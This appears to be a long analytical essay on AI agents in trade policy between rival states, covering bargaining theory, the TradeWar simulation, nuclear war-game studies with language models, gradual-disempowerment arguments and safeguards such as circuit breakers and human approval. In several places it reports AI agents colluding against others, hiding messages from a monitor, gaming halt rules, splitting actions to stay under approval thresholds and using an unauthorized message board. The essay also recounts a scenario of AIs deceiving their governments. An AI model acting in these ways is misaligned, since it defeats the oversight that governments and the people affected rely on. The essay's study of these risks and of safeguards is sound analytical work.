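Fearon finds this explanation less convincing than the others. A could take the licence and pay B 40, or the two states could link the licence to another dispute. They could also draw lots with a 60 per cent chance for A, which would give each side the same odds as a trade war without the cost. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Governments usually treat an issue as indivisible because of domestic politics or custom. A dispute over the Spanish throne set off the war between France and Prussia in 1870, and Fearon remarks that probably nobody thought of having the two candidates take turns.

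AI agents could help by searching far more combinations of payments, quotas and concessions than a human team could. But they could also make a divisible prize indivisible if their instructions were too narrow. An agent authorized to change only tariffs could not offer B a payment of 40. A human negotiator would probably phone the minister for permission, while an agent might just report that no deal was possible.

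### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Fearon's model covers parties whose aims partly differ. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses a broader classification with three kinds of failure. Miscoordination occurs when agents want the same outcome but choose incompatible actions. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different aims fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for them. Collusion occurs when agents that ought to compete cooperate at somebody else's expense.

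Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They trained one on American driving rules, where drivers move right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, where they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. A similar failure could occur in trade. Suppose A and B both want a vaccine to cross their border quickly, but A's system issues an import permit only after receiving B's export certificate, and B's system issues the certificate only after receiving A's permit. The vaccine would then stay in a warehouse until an official noticed the problem.

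For an example of conflict, suppose A needs B's gallium, a metal used in electronics, and B needs A's chips. Each state's agent holds back export licences because it predicts that the other will give in first, and factories in both countries close. Language models have done badly at a similar problem. Piatti and colleagues (2024), whose work the same survey describes, had 15 models manage shared fish stocks, pastures and pollution. The best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases. When one agent took too much, others often took more too.

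Collusion could resemble the case of the two mineral exporters, whose agents learned to keep supplies short. If such agents could exchange messages, officials might read the messages to try to prevent collusion, but this would not always work. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 got a hidden message past an equally capable monitor 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the older GPT-3.5.

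The survey also lists seven risk factors for these failures, including private information, commitment problems, and unstable dynamics such as the tariff loops described earlier. Network effects are another, because a deal between two states can divert goods to a third. Security is also on the list, because a rival could hack a negotiating agent or trick it into revealing its lowest acceptable offer.

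The way a ministry selects its agents can also affect bargaining, though less obviously. It will keep using an agent that seems to perform well and replace one that doesn't. If it measures performance by how badly the other side did, it may end up with an agent that chooses a damaging dispute over a fair deal. The choice of supplier may matter too. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), successful strategies passed from one generation of agents to the next. Groups of Claude agents cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time, while cooperation among GPT-4 agents started at about 70 per cent and fell. Gemini agents often cooperated less than 60 per cent of the time. Those models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about their successors.

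The last factor, emergent agency, means that a group of agents has goals or abilities that no single member has. The idea is harder to apply to a negotiation between two agents, but it could matter if each ministry used hundreds.

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has described how learning by AI agents could turn a rivalry between states into conflict. In its hypothetical scenario, one state's agent attacks computer networks and another's defends them. The attacker learns that more aggressive methods get it further into the network, and the defender learns that hitting back works better than blocking. Each agent is doing its job, but without human oversight the two could escalate to attacks with physical consequences.

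SIPRI also notes that AI companies mostly test their own agents, and that no framework requires or enables them to test how agents from different companies behave together. Its researchers propose neutral environments for such tests. Rival governments would be unlikely to submit their negotiating agents, but testers could examine the commercial models those agents were built on.

### TradeWar, a simulated trade negotiation

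The experiment closest to bargaining between states' trade agents is TradeWar, the simulation by Kong and colleagues in which a concession to one supplier reduces the others' shares. Its main purpose was to test whether the deals language models make are worth anything once someone has to carry them out.

Six imaginary countries trade for five simulated years. Each agent sees its own country's shortages and targets, and a public board shows everyone's tariffs. No agent can see how urgently another country needs a deal or the worst terms it would accept, so the agents face Fearon's problem of private information.

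Once a year, countries can invite each other to talks lasting up to 50 rounds. If two agents agree, the program turns their agreement into exact terms, such as a 5 per cent tariff on advanced technology or a larger share of a country's cobalt imports. It rejects impossible terms and asks both sides to sign the rest, and only signed terms take effect.

At the end of each quarter, the program works out how much each exporter delivers. If an exporter has promised more than it can produce, the program rations its output. Suppose a country can produce 100 tonnes of cobalt but has orders for 60, 50 and 40 tonnes. If all three buyers have equal priority, each gets two-thirds of its order, or about 40, 33 and 27 tonnes.

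Kong and colleagues score each country with an Economic Health Index:

index = 100 × (0.20 × growth + 0.20 × trade balance + 0.15 × unemployment + 0.15 × inflation + 0.15 × export targets + 0.15 × import targets).

Each item is a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is best. Economists might dispute some of the judgments in the formula. For example, a trade surplus lowers the score as much as a deficit of the same size, and the trade balance score falls to zero once either reaches 10 per cent of the economy.

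In each game, one type of agent ran three countries and another type ran the other three. The table shows each type's average over its games against all the other types.

| Agent | How it works | Talks that reached agreement | Economic health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks permitted actions at random | 15% | 38.4 |
| Rule-based | Follows fixed rules about shortages and economic pressure | 35% | 46.9 |
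| Prompted model | A language model told to reason step by step | 75% | 57.1 |
| Model with memory | The same, with a record of the current game | 80% | 60.2 |
| Adaptive agent | Also profiles opponents, plans, and learns from what each deal delivered | 85% | 68.8 |

The prompted model agreed to deals in three-quarters of its talks, but its health score was only 57.1, compared with 68.8 for the adaptive agent. Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to a deal's value. The averages only partly support this, because the agents that agreed more often also had healthier economies. The records of individual talks are better evidence, and Kong and colleagues use them to describe two kinds of failure.

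In a "superficial agreement trap", the agents agree in conversation, but the program cannot turn their words into valid signed terms. For example, they may promise each other broad market access without naming a product or tariff. In an "execution-binding failure", the terms are valid but deliver little, perhaps because the exporter has too little capacity or the agents chose the wrong product. In one case, a country was 24 per cent short of its target for machinery exports. A friendly but broad agreement reduced the gap only to 21 per cent, while a narrower deal on a specific share and tariff reduced it to 10 per cent.

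Human negotiators also make deals that change little. In January 2020 China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels, but it fell far short. Automated talks could produce many more such deals. An official who read only the transcripts would see polite negotiations that ended in agreement, and would need the delivery figures to learn that little had changed.

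The adaptive agent also coped better with shocks. When Kong and colleagues blocked a high-technology export, the adaptive agent's score fell by 17 per cent and the prompted model's by 32 per cent. When they halved an energy exporter's capacity, the scores fell by 25 and 42 per cent respectively.

Kong and colleagues warn that TradeWar is not a model of real diplomacy and does not predict policy. They designed the adaptive agent and the simulation together, so the agent may be unusually well suited to the simulation. Different weights in the health index might also change the ranking. All the language-model agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and current models might avoid many of these mistakes without special design.

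The simulation also leaves out the commitment problem. Once both countries sign a deal, the program applies its terms, and neither government can cancel it after an election. Doing well in TradeWar therefore shows that agents can find workable deals, but not that they can bargain with a state that might break its word.

### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers have studied military crises for longer. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated in some way, and arms races developed even when the countries began on neutral terms, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Those models are now several generations old, so the study mainly matters as the start of this line of research.

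In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models: GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. They played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war.

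| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played only 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7 per cent is a single case. In 95 per cent of games, both sides made nuclear signals such as alerts and demonstrations, but this figure does not measure the use of nuclear weapons.

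No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. Threats rarely persuaded the other side to back down. After a nuclear signal or attack, the opponent reduced its level of escalation only a quarter of the time.

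Deadlines changed behaviour. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time it faced another model. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. Its opponents did not expect the change. In one game, Claude was close to victory one turn before the end and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. Claude had relied on GPT-5.2's past behaviour, which became a poor guide once the deadline left GPT-5.2 with little to lose.

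### How much the rules of the game explain

Payne's instructions and rules may well have produced much of this behaviour. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable, and when Gemini and Claude played that leader, both wrote about exploiting their reputation for unpredictability. In one scenario, Payne told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Language models are also trained on a great deal of writing about nuclear strategy, as well as fiction, and may play a leader in a crisis much as a novelist would write one.

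The results also depended on simulated accidents. The program had a small probability of replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell when this happened. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times through such an accident, though it had already chosen very severe actions. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately, and only once. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

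Every game also ended with a winner and a loser, so a compromise that avoided war would not have counted as a success for both countries. This gave the models less incentive to compromise than real governments would have.

These objections weaken the claim that language models are naturally warlike, but they don't explain why the models behaved differently under the same rules. Gemini's actions matched its announcements about half the time, while the other two models' did so nearly three-quarters of the time. Sensitivity to instructions is also a risk, because a government would have to write instructions for its own agent. Payne cites a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected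 their choices. If a ministry told its trade agent that this was the last chance to stop a rival, the agent might bargain much harder than the ministry intended.

### From war games to trade talks

A war game is a poor guide to how often trade agents would make concessions. Trade deals consist largely of concessions, since each side lowers a barrier in return for something it wants, and both can gain. In TradeWar, even the prompted model reached agreement in 75 per cent of its talks. TradeWar and Payne's games used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the models in Payne's games refused to concede partly because of the setting.

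TradeWar's program enforces every signed term, while models in Payne's games were free to act against what they had announced. Real trade agreements fall between these extremes, because a state can break one but may then face retaliation, a legal complaint or less trust in the next negotiation. Governments would learn more about the commitment problem from an experiment in which agents could sign trade deals and later break them, with penalties for doing so, than from either of these experiments.

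Other differences make trade safer. A government can reverse a tariff but not a nuclear strike. Third countries can also mediate a trade dispute or supply missing goods, whereas Payne's games had only two players. But fear of a tariff doesn't restrain human leaders the way fear of nuclear war does, so a state might allow an agent far more freedom in trade than in a military crisis.

The effect of deadlines is the result most worth testing in trade. Tariff truces expire on fixed dates, and negotiators often make their final offers just before them. Trade deadlines are usually less final than those in Payne's games because governments can extend them, as the United States and China did more than once in 2025. An agent might not account for this unless somebody told it. A ministry could find out by running the same simulated talks with a fixed deadline, an extendable one and none, and comparing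 the agent's last offers.

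## The argument that people would lose track and could not step in

Runaway tariffs, crashes, collusion, misread rules and failed talks are separate ways for automated trade policy to go wrong. Some researchers fear something broader. They think people may hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody can follow the result or end it. Applied to trade between rival states, the argument has three premises:

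1. Rivalry pushes states to delegate trade policy to AI agents.
2. Nobody could explain what the agents did to each other.
3. People could not halt or reverse it.

If all three are true, people would lose control of the exchange even if every agent obeyed its own government.

### Where the argument comes from

The AI researcher Andrew Critch set out an early version of this argument in a 2021 blog post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Critch tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction but "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause". In one, companies automate their management. Those with fewer people in charge close deals faster, so competitors copy them. Automated construction, materials and power companies increasingly trade with each other until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone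 outside it. The web gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't. One careful company could not have prevented this, because less careful ones would have taken its customers.

Critics asked why an obedient AI manager wouldn't warn its company's board where this was leading. Critch replied that the board would already have cut back its meetings with the manager, because the meetings slowed the company down. Every board would want the others to stop cutting back, but none could arrange it. A trade ministry might do the same. Suppose officials approve each decision their customs agent makes, then find that the rival's agent responds in hours while theirs waits days for approval. They could tell it to stop asking for approval and just report once a week. The agent would still be obedient, because the officials had ordered it to act without them.

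*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to governments. A state has to listen to its citizens to some degree because it needs their work, taxes and military service. If AI did most of the work, the state would need them less. People could then lose influence without any AI system seizing power. Trade disputes may be an example. When a tariff closes a factory, its workers complain and vote, which gives the government a reason to settle. If the factory employed almost nobody, fewer workers would complain, though consumers would still notice higher prices.

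AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, has two endings. In one, an American AI and a Chinese AI have goals that their makers never intended. Each tells its own government that the other side is building terrifying weapons, while the two secretly agree to support each other against people. Officials cannot check what the American system is doing because it designed much of the software that monitors it. AI 2027 presents this as one of many possible outcomes.

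These accounts are all conjecture, and none examines trade policy in detail. AI 2027 also depends on AI systems deceiving the people they work for. Critch's story and Kulveit and colleagues' argument don't need that assumption, so they are easier to defend.

### Does rivalry push states to delegate?

Brunnermeier describes two feedback loops that could lead people to delegate more and more. In the "learning loop", people give AI agents more work, AI companies learn from this use, and people give the improved agents still more work. In the "complexity loop", many agents interact in ways that people find hard to follow, so people bring in more agents to cope, which makes the interactions even harder to follow. For example, a customs agency might begin by using AI to find false declarations. Smugglers would then use AI to write more convincing ones, and soon no officer could do the job without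 AI.

Brunnermeier discusses these loops under the heading of an AI arms race, but a single country's banks could set off both without a rival state. He does not estimate how strong the loops are, so it is unclear whether delegation would keep growing or level off.

Secrecy between rivals could even weaken the learning loop. Brunnermeier points out that companies reveal private knowledge to an AI supplier in their prompts, before they receive any answer. A ministry that asked a commercial model to plan a negotiation would reveal its plans to the supplier, so it would have good reason to forbid the supplier to learn from them.

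Rivalry may add pressure to decide quickly where speed wins customers. A foreign buyer facing a two-month wait for an American export licence might turn to a state that answered in a day, and American firms would then ask for faster decisions. The pressure would also depend on how close the competitors were. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario on the AI Futures Project's blog, gives the leading American AI company two competitors only a month behind. A company in that position would lose its lead if it spent two months checking a system. A state with a large lead could take more time for review.

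In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). But he blamed cuts to staff and resources, not competition with another state. He also wanted agents to have minimal privileges, and would let them run without a person only on well-protected networks with continuous monitoring. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, which has a larger role in trade, argued for keeping humans in the loop.

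Finance is further along, but people still make many of the decisions there. Large American banks are giving agents jobs in trading and treasury, according to *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026). *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported that nearly half the firms in a survey of capital markets were using generative AI in their actual operations by late November 2026, but gave it little autonomy. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders interviewed that month thought agents were a long way from replacing them, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. Traders have an obvious interest in believing this, and AI is improving fast enough that their forecast could soon be out of date. Still,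 finance has strong competition, good data and decades of experience with automation. If firms there remain reluctant to let agents act alone, competition by itself will not necessarily lead trade ministries to let agents do so.

The law is another obstacle. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to set duties, and the president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Congress has passed much of its tariff power to the president, so a person still holds it. In the European Union, member governments authorise trade negotiations, and the European Parliament has to approve most of the agreements.

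These laws determine who must sign a measure, but they don't stop an AI agent from working out the figures. A president could sign an order every morning with rates that software had chosen overnight. The law also allows formulas. The World Trade Organization's agreement on agriculture lets some members add a duty when imports pass a preset volume or prices fall below a preset level. Software could apply such a rule without changing who makes the law. The decision to open a container or stop a payment doesn't need a parliamentary vote.

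There is therefore little evidence that rivalry is the main reason governments delegate work to AI systems. Better evidence shows that they delegate, especially in enforcement, because they have more cases than their staff can handle.

### Could anyone explain what the agents did?

Rival states have reasons to hide how their systems work, so perhaps nobody would have both sides' records of an exchange. Agents may also coordinate in ways their developers never planned. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated test agents had used an unauthorized message board.

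However, AI could also help people explain what other AI has done. Brunnermeier thinks AI may make flash crashes easier to understand, and that a regulator using it could monitor markets faster and on a larger scale than any human examiner could.

Suppose A's customs system holds 10,000 containers from B in one week, and B's system holds 8,000 from A. A's investigators sort their logs with an AI tool, which suggests that most of A's holds followed a sudden change in the product codes on B's declarations. The investigators can test this by running a copy of A's system on the same shipments with the old codes. The copy holds only 2,000 containers, so the change in codes seems to account for the other 8,000 that A held.

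The test is incomplete because it keeps B's behaviour fixed. If A had held fewer containers, B's system might have held fewer too, and that might have changed what A did the next day. To find out, the investigators need B's system or a good imitation of it. They could train an imitation on B's past responses, but it would be least reliable in unusual weeks, which are the ones they most want to explain.

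Even a correct explanation could be too complicated to use. Brunnermeier cites the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that AI is better at producing and checking proofs than at explaining them. A proof can be correct without adding to what mathematicians understand if none of them can absorb it. Similarly, an AI tool might produce an accurate 5,000-page account of the customs dispute that nobody in either ministry could follow.

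Officials would not always need the whole account, though. If they only wanted to know which setting to change, they could ask the tool for a suggestion, try it and count the holds. People can also learn from AI. After AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players, human players became more inventive.

How well people keep up may depend on how quickly AI spreads. Brunnermeier sketches a slow transition in which society's understanding falls at first, then recovers as people build new institutions. In a fast transition, understanding falls so far that people no longer know enough to regulate AI, and they keep falling further behind. The sketch isn't based on data, so we can't use it to judge which course we are on.

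Among other proposals for keeping up, Brunnermeier suggests giving supervisors better AI than the firms they supervise. No company could release a model until the public supervisor had a more capable one. Even if this works within a country, it cannot work between rival states, because they cannot each have better AI than the other.

The premise that people would lose track is too strong, because investigators could probably explain parts of most exchanges given enough time and records. More plausibly, they would lack the other state's half of the records, or would finish after most of the harm had occurred.

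### Circuit breakers and kill switches

People may be able to stop an exchange that they can't explain. In markets, circuit breakers give people time to work out what is happening and let slower buyers enter. Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have helped to contain flash crashes, but warns that to an AI trader a halt rule is "just another specification to game". Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it, pushing the price towards the threshold. AI traders could get better at exploiting this "magnet effect", set off a halt to freeze out their rivals, or prepare to profit from the auction that reopens the market.

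A circuit breaker in trade policy could have the same weakness. Suppose A's system matches B's tariff increases but freezes for 30 days after adding 20 points. B's agent could add 20 points, wait for A to match them and freeze, and then add 15 more without a response. A could protect itself by letting officials lift the freeze at any time. The breaker would then guarantee only that a person looked at the dispute before it went further, which may be all A needs.

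A kill switch turns the AI off altogether. Brunnermeier argues that in a market this might cause more chaos than it prevented. Traders often hold one investment to offset losses on another, and a sudden shutdown could leave them holding only one of the two. Algorithms also supply most of the standing offers to buy and sell, so other traders would have few others to trade with. If society came to depend on AI trading, a government might be unable to use the switch. He compares this to electronic payments, which cash could not easily replace. When a blackout hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025, card payments failed and people could pay only in cash.

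Customs agencies could become dependent in the same way. Suppose a port clears 10,000 containers a day with the help of AI, and its 50 officers can each check 40 a day by hand. If the government switched off the AI, the officers would clear 2,000 containers a day and leave 8,000 waiting. Officials would come under pressure to turn it back on before anyone had found the fault. If the port kept a list of trusted traders whose containers could skip checks, and those traders sent 7,000 of the 10,000, the backlog would grow by only 1,000 a day. That would give investigators much more time, but it would also let some smugglers through.

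Stepping in would take skill as well as staff. People who rely on satellite navigation find it harder to get around without it, and officers who had only ever confirmed a computer's choices might not know how to pick out a suspicious container.

### Places where only people decide

Brunnermeier would address the problems with both switches by preparing a fallback. He would split markets in two, with one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading that AI dominates. He likens this to the watertight compartments of a ship. If the AI venue failed, people could continue to trade in the slow one, and a regulator could let essential business move there. A kill switch would become more credible because using it would no longer stop all trade. People would also keep their trading skills in practice.

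Dividing the markets would leave each venue with fewer buyers and sellers than a single market, so trading would cost more on ordinary days and investors would share risks less widely. Brunnermeier thinks stopping a crisis from spreading justifies these drawbacks, but leaves open how to divide the markets without making the drawbacks too large.

A trade ministry could let software adjust duties on products such as toys but require officials to make every decision about medicine, food and power station parts. A failure in the automated system would then not disrupt the most important supplies. Officials would also have to handle inspections and payments for those goods, since a low tariff on medicine doesn't help if software holds up the shipment.

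The United States and China already have something slightly similar to a human fallback. Their new Board of Trade is to agree on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). People run it, so it could keep working during a dispute between automated systems. But it covers non-sensitive goods such as farm products and holiday decorations, and a human fallback would be more useful for goods that neither country can easily do without.

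### Approvals and simple rules

A government could require a person to approve decisions above a certain size. Brunnermeier sees a trade-off in setting this threshold, because one that is too high lets the AI agent act unchecked when it matters most, while one that is too low leads people to approve everything without reading it. An official who received 400 requests in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each.

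An agent might also split a decision to stay below the approval threshold. If an increase of more than five points needed approval, the agent could make five separate increases of two points. A limit on the total increase over three months would prevent this, but officials would still be approving actions they might not understand. Brunnermeier has no complete answer to this problem, which is partly why he prefers simple rules.

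His "blunt" rules have few conditions and no exceptions. A detailed rule gives a clever opponent more to exploit, and writing a good one requires the understanding that regulators may lack. He supports this with a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll about an employer who does not know all the ways a worker might act. The contract that guarantees the employer the most in the worst case simply pays the worker a fixed share of output.

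For tariffs, a blunt rule might forbid software to raise any duty by more than five percentage points a quarter, whatever the other state does. In the earlier example, where both states responded at a rate of 1.1, A's tariff rose from 10 per cent to 640 per cent in ten rounds. If each round took a quarter and both states had the five-point limit, A's tariff could reach at most 60 per cent. Officials could know this without understanding either system, and they would have two and a half years to intervene instead of however long the machines took to complete ten rounds.

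The limit would also delay a justified response. If B began to sell steel far below cost, A's software could add only five points, the same as for a minor dispute. Brunnermeier concedes that blunt rules penalise good and bad risks alike, and calls adopting them a retreat. A person could still approve a larger increase, but every exception would restore some of the discretion that an opponent might exploit.

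Fighting collusion would require different measures. Brunnermeier suggests making firms liable for the outcome, so investigators would not have to prove that the firms' AI agents intended to collude. He also suggests that regulators randomise when trades clear, publish less precise data and require a mixture of AI designs. These steps would make it harder for agents to notice and punish a rival that stopped colluding. States that export a mineral could similarly publish their quotas late and in rounded figures, though outsiders would then find the exchange harder to follow.

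### Agents that want permission

These measures constrain an agent from outside. Brunnermeier also considers building agents that have a reason to accept human control. Such an agent would treat its instructions as possibly misleading evidence of what its owners want. The idea comes from a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

Suppose an agent wants to hold a shipment. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the hold would benefit the government by $10 million, and a 40 per cent chance that it would do $10 million of harm. Acting alone would be worth

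0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = $2 million on average.

If the agent asks an official who can always tell a good hold from a bad one, the official will allow only the good ones, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = $6 million. The agent therefore does better by asking. If the official is right with probability q, whether the hold is good or bad, asking is worth

0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 4.

This is more than $2 million only if q is above 0.6. An official who decided by coin toss would lower the value to $1 million, so the agent would do better to act alone. The agent therefore has an incentive to accept human control only if people understand the decision reasonably well. If they stopped understanding it, this safeguard would fail along with ordinary approvals.

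A perfectly deferential agent would also consider only its own government's wishes, so two such agents could still carry on a trade war that both governments had ordered.

### Who could pull the switch for two states?

No institution can halt two rival governments' systems at once, as a stock exchange can halt trading. *Preventing a flash war*, an essay about military AI from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, likewise argues that in combat, people on one side may pause while the other side's systems continue. The essay blames fast traders for the 2010 flash crash more firmly than the evidence allows, but its argument about control doesn't depend on that claim.

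A government can still halt its own side, as China did in April 2025. The difficulty is that each government would prefer the other to stop first. Suppose a dispute costs each side $8 billion a month while it continues. If one side stops, it loses $5 billion because the other's barriers stay in place, while the other side loses only $2 billion. A would rather stop than let the dispute continue. But if A thinks B will stop this month with probability p, waiting costs A an average of

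2p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 6p,

which is less than 5 when p is above one-half. If both governments think the other is more likely than not to stop, neither will, and both lose $8 billion. Each could have perfect control over its own system and still let the dispute continue.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay proposes a treaty that would require a common circuit breaker in all military AI systems. Officials would measure escalation by the number of combatants, fronts and kinds of weapon. If the conflict escalated too quickly, the systems on every side would pause or reduce attacks, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening. An aggressor could still achieve its aims by staying just below the threshold. The essay therefore suggests designing measures that catch subtler aggression and allow defenders a proportionate response, while accepting that defenders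 may lose some ground.

Escalation would be easier to measure in trade because governments publish tariffs. But a badly designed circuit breaker would favour whichever state moved first. If two states agreed to freeze tariffs after a combined rise of 30 points in a month, one state could add 29 points on the first day and leave the other only one. Giving each state its own allowance of 15 points would avoid this. The agreement would also have to cover slow inspections and refused export licences, which are harder to see.

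### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have started to set up a way to warn each other about AI incidents. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out chip export controls. Days later, after President Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

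The two governments' announcements are almost identical, but they use different names for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House using "SI", short for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government using "AI". The sentences announcing the channel do not define an SI or AI incident. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the Chinese statement gave few details. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

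Bessent said in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement from the talks included this. None of these public commitments requires a person to take part in decisions about tariffs, licences or customs holds.

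The channel could still help in a trade dispute. If A's customs system held thousands of B's containers by mistake, A could tell B that nobody had ordered the hold, and B might then keep its own system from retaliating. But B would have reason to doubt the message, since a government that wanted to disrupt B's trade without taking the blame would say the same thing. A could make the message more believable by releasing the containers and paying the exporters for the delay. The channel would also have to work quickly. A call the next morning would be soon enough for most tariffs but could be too late for fresh food.

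### Warning signs and small promises

A channel is more useful if both sides have agreed beforehand when to use it. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a Harvard fellow who has worked on international efforts against money laundering, proposes shared warning signs for dangerous AI development. Wagman argues that Washington and Beijing don't trust each other but that neither wants to lose control of its AI. They could agree to slow or pause certain work if, for example, AI began to do much more AI research on its own or tried to manipulate its tests in more sophisticated ways. They would need to set these signs before either side was close to a disaster.

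Wagman accepts that perfect checking is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable enough and costly enough to deter states. If breaking an agreement would bring a state $100 million and getting caught would cost it $400 million, the other side would need to catch more than a quarter of breaches to deter it.

For trade, warning signs could include the number of containers each state's software holds without human review, or how quickly one state's measures follow the other's. Two governments might agree that if automatic holds on each other's goods doubled in a week, both would switch to human review for three days. Exporters know when customs holds their goods, so each government could check much of the other's compliance by asking its own firms. But firms that received no explanation might not know whether software or an official had made the decision.

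Checking the AI systems themselves would be harder. Rodriguez and Cox describe "Plan A", a proposed agreement between the United States and China in which each country would regulate its own companies and the others could verify what it was doing. About 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare, and the first checking equipment would cost less than $10 billion. Such checks could help limit the development of very powerful AI but would reveal little about trade policy. An AI customs agent might use only a tiny share of one data centre, and measuring that share would not show an inspector when the agent retaliates.

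States also reduce the risk of war through confidence-building measures, small steps that make their intentions clearer. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to warn each other before certain missile launches, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. Trade ministries could likewise announce major updates to their customs software and keep an official available at all hours to answer the other side's questions.

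The two states could also label each measure as automatic or ordered by a person. A government could lie by calling a deliberate embargo automatic, so the label would be more reliable if every automatic measure expired after 72 hours unless an official signed it. Mistakes would then end without anyone having to step in, and a government that wanted to keep an embargo would need an official to sign it. Either state could adopt the expiry rule alone. It would still be exposed to the other state's measures, but its own mistakes would no longer stay in place for months.

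### How much of the argument survives

For tariffs, the weakest premise is that people could not halt the exchange. One government can stop matching increases, as China did, or set a limit before it turns the software on. Reversing the damage is harder because both sides usually have to lower their barriers. The premise is more convincing for customs holds and payments, where much of the harm may occur before anyone can act, and for collusion, where the governments that could end a shortage are the ones profiting from it.

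There is little direct evidence for the premise about rivalry. The argument does not depend on it, however, because states that delegated trade policy only to save money could end up in the same position.

If people could halt an exchange but not explain it, they would have to decide whether to turn the systems back on without knowing what had gone wrong. This might happen repeatedly, with several days of trade lost to each failure. Such a pattern seems more likely than a dispute that nobody can stop, and a good manual fallback would greatly reduce the losses.

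If people could explain an exchange but not halt it, better AI tools for investigators would be of limited use. Officials might know which two rules were responsible while each government waited for the other to change its rule first. The governments would need to negotiate an agreement, preferably before the dispute began.

If governments kept people in charge of trade decisions, they would avoid the risk that the other two premises describe. Keeping that choice open is easiest now, while customs officers and licensing officials still know how to do the work themselves.
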